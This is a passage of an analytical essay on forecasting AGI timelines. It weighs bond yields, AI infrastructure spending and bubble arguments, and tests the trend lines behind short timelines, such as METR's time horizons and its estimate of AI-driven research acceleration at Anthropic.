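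The IEA fairly points out that its main scenarios show what would happen under stated policies and are not predictions. But many readers used them as predictions, and a bank and a ministry that both planned around the IEA's figures were not two independent sources. Even Greenpeace's optimistic 2009 scenario was too cautious. It put capacity at 921 gigawatts in 2030, and the world passed that in 2022.

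Solar power beat nearly every forecast, but its investors did not necessarily profit. Prices fell so fast that several leading manufacturers, including Germany's Q-Cells and the main subsidiary of China's Suntech, became insolvent in 2012 and 2013, and shareholders in those companies lost their money.

Other cases of shared pessimism are at least as extreme. Odlyzko describes an early 1980s study by the consultancy McKinsey that told AT&T to expect 800,000 mobile phone subscribers in the United States by 2000, when there turned out to be over 100 million. Around the time Google started, so many people thought web search was unimportant that Yahoo was happy to pay other companies to provide it. In AI, most researchers avoided neural networks for more than a decade after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of simple ones in 1969, but all of today's leading AI models use them.

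Sometimes both sides of an argument make the same mistake. Early railways increased the demand for horses, because people and goods had to get to the station. Supporters and opponents of the railways had both expected demand to fall, and argued only about whether that would be good. An analyst who surveyed both camps would have found complete agreement on a false prediction.

### Why famous crashes give no base rate

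A count of past booms that ended badly is poor evidence that the AI boom probably will too, since historians of bubbles mostly choose their cases because they burst. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, quotes the economist Charles Kindleberger's history of financial crises, which explicitly leaves out business cycles that did not end in a crisis. A book that covers only crashes will have a crash rate of 100%, whatever the true rate is. Ten crashes would give a base rate of 83% if there had been 12 comparable booms, but 10% if there had been 100.

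One of the missing cases is the earlier British railway mania of the 1830s. Investors committed over 8% of GDP to new lines, and cost overruns roughly doubled the bill. Share prices soared in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed. At the start of 1840, a large group of railways, excluding the three best-established lines, had a market value of £14.9 million, less than the £18 million shareholders had put in. Anyone compiling a list of failed booms that year would have included the railway mania.

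Yet the lines opened and traffic grew, so how good the investment looked depended on the year. As a share of the money invested, dividends at 52 established railways rose from 4.3% in early 1843 to 7.3% in 1847, when government bonds paid about 3%. An investor who had bought one share in the London and South Western Railway and met every later call for money would have put in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and owned shares worth £172.

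This success helped cause the disaster of the 1840s. Critics had called the first mania madness, and investors remembered that the critics had been wrong. The investors were also using a reference class, which contained one very recent and very relevant case.

Stories of excessive pessimism have the same flaw. People remember the mobile phone forecast because it was so wrong, and have forgotten the many dull technologies that pessimists judged correctly. To estimate how often excessive optimism or pessimism occurs, an analyst would have to list booms or forecasts by features visible at the time, such as investment as a share of GDP, and only then look up how they ended. Without such a list, the cases can illustrate how errors spread but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

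### Checking whether opinions are independent

Some practical checks follow from these mechanisms:

- **Trace the figures.** Follow each striking number back to whoever measured it, and see whether its meaning changed on the way. If five forecasters shortened their timelines because of METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, their forecasts rest on one estimate.
- **Look at the order.** Find out who answered before seeing anyone else's answer. In a survey or tournament, the first private answers are better evidence of independent agreement than the ones people gave after months of discussion, even if discussion made the forecasts more accurate.
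- **Multiply it out.** Work out what the shared belief implies in physical or financial terms a few years ahead. This caught both the railway revenues and the internet traffic, and it needed no inside information.
- **Compare words with incentives.** Ask what each person would lose by being wrong alone, and whether they could profit from a forecast they don't believe.
- **Look for shared assumptions among opponents.** If people who disagree about everything else accept the same premise, check that premise separately.
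- **Count the decision-makers.** Ten research programs with one funder may reflect a single opinion.

If a consensus fails these checks, the analyst should give it less weight but not assume the opposite, because the cascade in the model is still right three times out of four. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the opinions are correlated, which the analyst has to estimate before combining them into a single probability.

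## What share prices and spending say about AI timelines

A share price depends on the profits investors expect a company to make and on the interest rate they use to discount them. The expected date of AGI affects both, but so do competition, debt and the cost of chips. This makes share prices hard to read as forecasts of AGI, even though investors, unlike people answering surveys, lose money when they are wrong.

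*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes how differently markets reacted to two Chinese AI models released near the frontier of capability. DeepSeek reported unusually low costs when it released R1 in January 2025. Investors concluded that AI would need less computing infrastructure, and shares in chip and data center companies fell sharply. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 at about the same price as other leading models, and the reaction was concentrated more among rival Chinese AI companies. Lower costs make capable AI easier to build, so the January 2025 losses were a sign of faster AI progress rather than slower.

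### Interest rates and expected growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, recommend watching real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone within ten years have little reason to save either. The standard equation is:

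r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, and it rises with the risk of extinction. σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI that doesn't cause extinction, gives 31%.

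If everyone knew that growth would jump from 1% to 30% five years from now, a ten-year bond would yield about 16.5% a year, the average of five years at 2% and five at 31%. In October 2026 the ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.10% before adjusting for inflation (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). On this model, investors weren't certain of such a boom.

Investors could still have thought a boom was possible. In the same example, a bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth 82 cents today if there is no boom and 19 cents if there is. If the boom has a 10% chance, the bond is worth about 76 cents, a yield of only 2.8%. A 20% chance gives a yield of 3.7%. Moderate rates are therefore strong evidence against investors being nearly certain of a boom, but weak evidence against their giving it a 10% or 20% chance.

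The calculation also depends on what the real interest rate would be without AI, which nobody knows precisely. If investors expect 2% inflation, the October yield is 3.1% in real terms. That would match a 14% chance of the boom if the real rate without AI were 2%, but only about a 1% chance if a higher ρ made that rate 3%.

Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. But none of those forecasters expected anything close to 30% growth, so applying this relationship to growth that fast means extrapolating far beyond the data.

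Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate investors use to discount them. For a share whose dividends grow with the economy, the price is 1/(r − g) times the yearly dividend. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel and the price doesn't change. If σ is 0.5, a permanent rise in growth from 1% to 30% cuts the price from 50 times the dividend to about three times. Expectations of AGI could therefore cause a stock market crash, although companies whose profits grew faster than the economy might still gain.

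### Objections to the interest rate argument

In the blog post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They thought that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Markets could underestimate AI if few traders take AGI seriously. Those who do can bet on higher interest rates, but they have little money compared with the size of the bond market. Chow and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if ordinary savers are short-sighted, as long as traders in financial markets look ahead. But professional investors often have short horizons too. A fund manager who correctly predicts AGI in 2032 could lose clients long before then, as managers who avoided technology shares in the late 1990s did. If AGI makes money irrelevant, the bet is profitable only if other investors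 come to expect AGI before it arrives.

The benefits of AI might also go to a small group. If most people expected to lose their jobs, they might save more, which would push interest rates down even as total output soared. However, concentrated gains could push rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which people's share of the gains depends on how much wealth they already have, so they compete to accumulate it. One-year interest rates in the model rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

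Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates valuable new products, for example, people might value an extra dollar as much when they are richer as they do today, so they would still want to save. That would break the link between growth and interest rates, but not the one between extinction risk and interest rates.

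These objections make low rates a poor argument for long timelines. They don't provide any evidence for short ones.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested the theory in *Pricing Transformative AI* by looking at how bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They compared yields 15 trading days before and after each release, then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. Long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around the releases, and only 2–3% of the sets of random dates showed an average change that large.

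The fall in yields is surprising, because the theory predicts that yields will rise if investors think AGI is getting closer. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases led investors to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance, or some combination of these. Savings would be useless in either extinction or extreme abundance, so bond prices can't be used to tell which of the two investors thought had become less likely.

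*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 releases up to December 2025. Yields still fell, mostly around releases that contributors to a crowdsourced forecast treated as good news about AI progress.

The effect looks too large to reflect only a change in beliefs about AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that the original estimates imply the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. If changing beliefs about extinction and abundance explained all of that, investors would have cut their estimate of the yearly chance of either outcome by three percentage points. Their initial estimate would have had to be at least 3% a year, or 26% over a decade, which is hard to believe of bond traders in early 2023.

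Björkegren also added more open models, whose weights can be downloaded, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones. The average effect was close to zero. Forecasts of AGI's date moved similarly around both kinds of release, so changes in the expected date can't explain why yields moved in opposite directions.

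The fall may have other causes. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether the fall has to mean lower expectations of growth. Until economists agree on what causes these movements, forecasters shouldn't change an AGI date because of them.

### Revenue, spending and debt in 2026

By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion in combined annualized revenue by July 2026. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and Ma (2026) reported in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that the filing showed the company's cash flow turned positive in the first half of the year. Six months is a short record for a business with such large computing bills.

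Spending on data centers is much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than the cash the companies' operations bring in.

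Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI data center campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt of power capacity. Based on a pipeline of projects, the United States would complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, at a cost of $7.5 trillion. Early spending on projects that finish after 2032 brings the 2025–2032 total to $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of GDP a year. This projection keeps changing. The March draft put the total at $8.2 trillion, and EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026) reports that a later version lowered the $10.3 trillion estimate to nearly $9 trillion.

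Companies are borrowing and selling shares to pay for AI spending. Morgan Stanley expects nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). In one week in late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares.

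Some of the borrowing is expensive. Meta financed most of its $30 billion Hyperion data center through outside investors, at an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid if it had borrowed the money itself. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra cost at more than $5 billion (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). Weaker companies pay far more. In October the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, passed 16%, a level that usually signals distress.

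### The autumn sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in October and November. On October 29 Alphabet lost about 12%, its worst day on record, after its cash flow became more negative. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, fell more than 30% in the six weeks after its record high on October 6, losing nearly $2 trillion in value. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during that time but later returned.

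The news behind these falls in share prices was mostly about cash, management and politics. Investors also worried that governments would restrict data centers. None of this shows that AI had stopped improving.

Bond yields don't show clearly what investors believed either. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that real borrowing costs had reached their highest level in more than a decade by August. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the year's rise in ten-year US yields was in real rates rather than expected inflation. According to the interest rate argument, real rates would rise if investors came to expect AGI sooner. But AI companies and governments were both selling large amounts of bonds, which would also push rates up.

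Brooks (2026) used the sell-off to test these explanations in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. If AI spending had driven yields up, yields should have fallen when investors became less confident about that spending. They barely moved in the first week of November, so Brooks blames government deficits for the rise. However, during another AI scare in mid-October, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points in a day, despite two bad inflation reports. Because the two episodes had opposite results, they can't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

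### The case for a bubble

The economist Stephen Roach makes the case for a bubble in *More to the Story than Nvidia* (2026). He accepts that AI is a technological breakthrough but thinks investors expect unrealistic financial returns. His main evidence is Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of AI spending at 3.6% of GDP a year, compared with an average of 1.1% for canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecoms. Roach concludes that the planned construction "won't happen".

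The 1.1% average overstates the contrast. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives 2.4% for railroads, 1.6% for highways, 1.1% for electrification and 0.8% for telecoms. Even with canals counted as zero, the average of the five would be about 1.2%, so Roach must be using revised figures or a different calculation. The AI projection is about 1.5 times the railroad figure, which is an average over 25 years. Britain spent an even larger share of its GDP on railways at the peak of the 1840s mania, so spending on this scale is possible.

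Roach's evidence on finance is stronger. Alphabet's net borrowing exceeded $75 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from about $11 billion a year earlier. The seven largest technology companies make up about 33% of the S&P 500's value, while internet shares were about 6% of the US market in February 2000. The comparison is loose because the seven also have large businesses that don't depend on AI. Roach adds that in November voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centers.

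The required revenue is a more direct test. To earn a 10% return, the new infrastructure would need to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years, or about 9% of US GDP. That is 37 times the annualized revenue OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July. Reaching it would require growth of about 83% a year. The leading AI companies grew much faster than that in 2025, but from a far smaller base. The comparison is rough, since cloud companies have other AI revenue and customers outside the United States also pay.

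Roach also cites the Nobel laureate Thomas Sargent, who thinks these investments imply unrealistically large growth in productivity and revenue. Sargent drew partly on *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which works backwards from the largest technology companies' investment to the productivity boom that would justify it. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with spending. An optimist could read the investment as evidence that executives expect such a boom, but executives may also be spending because they fear falling behind competitors.

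### The case that demand exceeds supply

The case against a bubble is that AI companies can't get enough computing power. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that deployment was limited mainly by the supply of capital, power and specialized infrastructure, no longer by software or demand. Microsoft reported strong cloud growth in the third quarter and still had positive free cash flow. The market analyst Ed Yardeni argues that shortages of money and electricity could prolong the boom by keeping companies from overbuilding.

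Demand for chips is weaker evidence than demand from people who use AI. Chipmakers invest in AI companies that then buy their chips, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data center campus for its customer OpenAI. Today's shortage may also give way to a surplus, which Van Nieuwerburgh expects "sooner or later", followed by a collapse in prices, as in other property cycles.

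Some investors have probably overpaid, particularly those who lent to weaker companies or financed data centers without committed customers. It's much less clear that the largest AI companies are overvalued, because that depends on whether they can keep growing so fast.

### A bubble and early AGI can both happen

A bubble means that investors paid more for AI assets than those assets will earn them. That is a separate claim from whether AGI will arrive soon, so there are four possibilities:

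| | AGI arrives soon | AGI does not arrive soon |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors overpaid** | AI does most cognitive work, but competition passes the benefits to customers and many data center owners go bankrupt | Revenue falls far short of spending, as it did in telecoms around 2000 |
| **Investors did not overpay** | AI companies and their suppliers keep much of the value of automated work | AI remains a tool for human workers, and customers pay enough to cover the cost |

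The two claims are partly linked, since early AGI would make very high revenue more likely. But a lender could seize a data center in 2028 and AGI could still arrive in 2029. AGI could also make today's chips obsolete, or cheap open models could take most of the profit.

### When a price should change a timeline

A price movement is evidence about timelines only if it would be more likely with one AGI date than another. The fall in Alphabet's share price in October would have been about as likely with AGI in 2028 as in 2045, so it should barely affect a forecast. Even an informative price movement may reflect evidence that a forecast already includes. If shares jump because a new model does well on a test, an analyst who has already counted the test result should not also count the jump.

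| Movement | Reasonable change to an AGI timeline |
|---|---|
| One AI company's shares fall after weak cash flow or a resignation | None |
| A new competitor takes profits from existing AI companies | None, unless its model is better or cheaper than expected |
| Chip shares fall because equally good AI needs less compute | Slightly earlier, if the savings are real |
| Bond yields move by 0.1 percentage points around a model release | None |
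| Long-term real yields rise by several points in many countries, without more borrowing or larger deficits | Earlier, or a higher risk of extinction |
| Borrowing costs force leading AI companies to cancel data centers | Later, if the forecast depends on more compute |

Financing matters most for the last of these, but its effects are slow. Getting power and permits for a large data center can take several years, so a funding squeeze in late 2026 would delay AGI forecast for 2030 more than AGI forecast for 2027. An analyst should therefore watch canceled construction and compute orders more closely than share prices.

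## Testing the trend lines behind short timelines

Most forecasts of AGI before 2030 extend a measured trend. The forecaster still has to choose where the trend line starts, how fast it rises, whether it bends and what level would count as AGI. Each choice can move the predicted date by a year or more.

### From three hours to a working year

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. METR times software engineers on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems and fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as:

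log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task, t is the time a human expert needs for it, α measures the AI's ability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and if β were 0.6 it would be about a fifth as long. METR leaves release dates out of this fit, so it observed the exponential growth over time rather than assuming it.

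In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. Suppose AI must handle projects that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to double log₂(2,000/3.1) = 9.3 times. AI would get there in mid-2029 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubles every seven.

The choice of 2,000 hours is a judgment, and other targets are easy to defend:

| Length of task at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
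|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 3.7 | Summer 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One month (167 hours) | 5.7 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | Summer 2030 | Autumn 2033 |

Making the target ten times longer adds only 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. But METR tests only software tasks, so even a ten-year horizon would not by itself amount to AGI.

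Both doubling times describe real data, but from different periods. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025, and faster towards the end. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At the rates in that interval, horizons would reach 2,000 hours between January 2029 and mid-2030. Switching to the seven-month doubling time shifts the date by more than the width of that range, so the choice of period matters more than the statistical error within one.

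In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra had to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one when forecasting 50% horizons for the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She guessed 24, in case the faster recent pace continued, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts had been much too conservative. However, the 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been barely better than January's best or already past her 80th percentile for the end of the year.

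The trend line may also bend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data. The curves match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. If the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, AI reaches a time horizon of 2,000 hours in mid-2028. If each doubling is instead 10% slower than the last, it takes until early 2031.

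### How good the measurements are

METR could not get a valid human completion time for 29% of its tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for each of those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst reworked the data to account for the uncertainty in those estimates and to include people's failed attempts, which METR had left out. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

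A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it moves the 2,000-hour date by five months at the faster pace or eight at the slower one. Even a fairly large error in today's horizon changes the forecast little, as long as the doubling time is right and continues to hold.

Nguyen and Fithian's criticism affects the doubling time too. They estimated from the data how much harder tasks become for AI as the time people need for them increases. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so a trend line that starts with it includes this easier range and may overstate the pace on longer tasks.

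METR's test set also has few long tasks. In January 2026 METR raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By March METR (2026) was warning that its results had become more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one modeling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Errors that grow with model ability are worse than a constant error because they change the slope of the trend.

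In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this progress was becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing code that an automatic test can check.

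Records of AI use inside companies suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths that OpenAI and Google had reported from their own work with horizons inferred from benchmark scores. For the best model on September 1, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

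| Starting point, autumn 2026 | 2,000 hours, doubling every 4 months | 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours (inferred from benchmarks) | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's internal work) | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the forecast in the second row may still be too early.

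One weakness of the comparison is that Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours by converting a general capability score into a time horizon. Another is that some requests inside a company may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, nobody could reach 80% success at any task length. Naam answers this objection and two others in an addendum, one of them being that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Even if all three objections are partly right, a factor of more than 100 is hard to explain away completely. Anyone who uses METR's horizon to predict when ordinary work will be automated should allow for a much lower starting point.

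### Six routes to 2027

The AI Futures Project does not rely on time horizons in its November 2026 forecast. Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and a larger simulation to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Several methods use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or related measures. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score. In the first method, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

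| Method | Date | What it extends or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate |
| Labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reported gains in productivity from AI keep growing exponentially |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks |
| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point on the index keeps adding more productivity than the last |
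| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | AI can keep accelerating AI research without more compute |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The six methods nearly agree, but this is weaker support than it seems because they are not independent. METR's estimate, the biggest influence on the group, directly determines the last date, and Lifland and colleagues also used the filtered simulation to decide which settings were plausible for the research taste method. Todd separately extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". This adds very little evidence because the third row uses the same kind of Anthropic data.

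The labor uplift method depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. In July, METR (2026) collected the available figures, including a roughly fourfold productivity gain in the documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and a roughly twofold gain in another study. Both figures came with strong cautions. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Only four of 18 people surveyed thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

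Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away if AI can keep accelerating its own improvement without extra compute, but does not estimate how likely that is. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration afterwards. A doubling in pace without a compute bottleneck is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments stops any speed-up early, though such a shortage could still begin to matter later.

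The AI Futures Model needs the closest look because it gives the earliest date. It simulates many possible futures in which AI takes over more of AI research, speeding up further progress. From METR's report, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. They kept only the simulated futures that reached about that figure in November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because the faster growth between the two months was less extreme in those futures.

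Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November at less than 4%. Filtering treats that speed-up as certain. Suppose instead that an analyst starts at 4% and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After the report, the analyst should put the probability that the speed-up is real at 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096) = 20%.

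Lifland and colleagues reasonably reply that their model was wrong and 4% was far too low. They list possible faults but reach no firm conclusion. But the filtered futures come from the same faulty model, so February 2027 is best read as what the model implies if METR is right, and it deserves less weight than the later dates.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

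The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

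METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in pace and AI is responsible for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8 = 1.74, close to the figure Lifland and colleagues used. The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Overall acceleration | AI's contribution if it explains 80% | AI's contribution if it explains 50% |
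|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 times | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 times | 2.41 | 1.73 |

Before the report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The figures in the table's first two rows cover almost the same range, from 1.14 to 1.31. An analyst who trusts the all-developer figure has little reason to shorten a timeline because of AI-driven research.

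Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but it says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's staff had also reached a similar figure. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure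 plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. These figures give the estimate some support, but they come from the same company's data.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Something other than AI or compute could still explain it.

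The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was late to a speed-up that OpenAI had already had. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In nostalgebraist's account, most of that speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Few people credited AI assistance for the first speed-up, because coding agents were still poor. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both.

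METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure is for the current acceleration. A late start on reinforcement learning should raise the rate once, after which it should stay at the new level, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, while acceleration caused by AI should continue as the models improve.

The public record is too short to show which is happening. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's released models alone fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same pace before and after. Including unreleased models rules out a jump without a change in pace. But a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), and a jump combined with a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fit well.

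Of the November methods, the research taste extrapolation depends on Anthropic's progress staying fast, whatever the cause, while the filtered simulation depends on AI being the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, a forecaster should drop February 2027 but can keep a date later that year, provided the faster rate lasts and AI's research taste improves with it.

### Why pretraining loss and capability scores disagree

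Less than three weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI's pretraining figures seemed to provide separate evidence of acceleration. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the company's published pretraining losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from about four to ten.

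The LessWrong user gw gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Once the company fixed its problems, it could apply its human researchers' delayed work and use computing power it already had, in several steps a few months apart. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

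The loss fell by 0.044 over the two slow years, and nine months at the new rate lowers it by another 0.117. Together that is 0.161 in two and three-quarter years, or about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the old rate. A delay could produce the whole break if OpenAI's underlying research had been good enough for 0.06 a year all along. In that case, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

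On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies use loss to decide when to slow down. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's view that part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account of a problem particular to OpenAI. The companies measured loss on different text, so nobody can compare the levels directly.

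If OpenAI's models suddenly began improving several times faster, broad capability scores should show it, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching break in its trend. On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation. Benchmarks, unlike loss, let a model write many tokens before it answers. Models differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and that skill can improve while loss barely changes.

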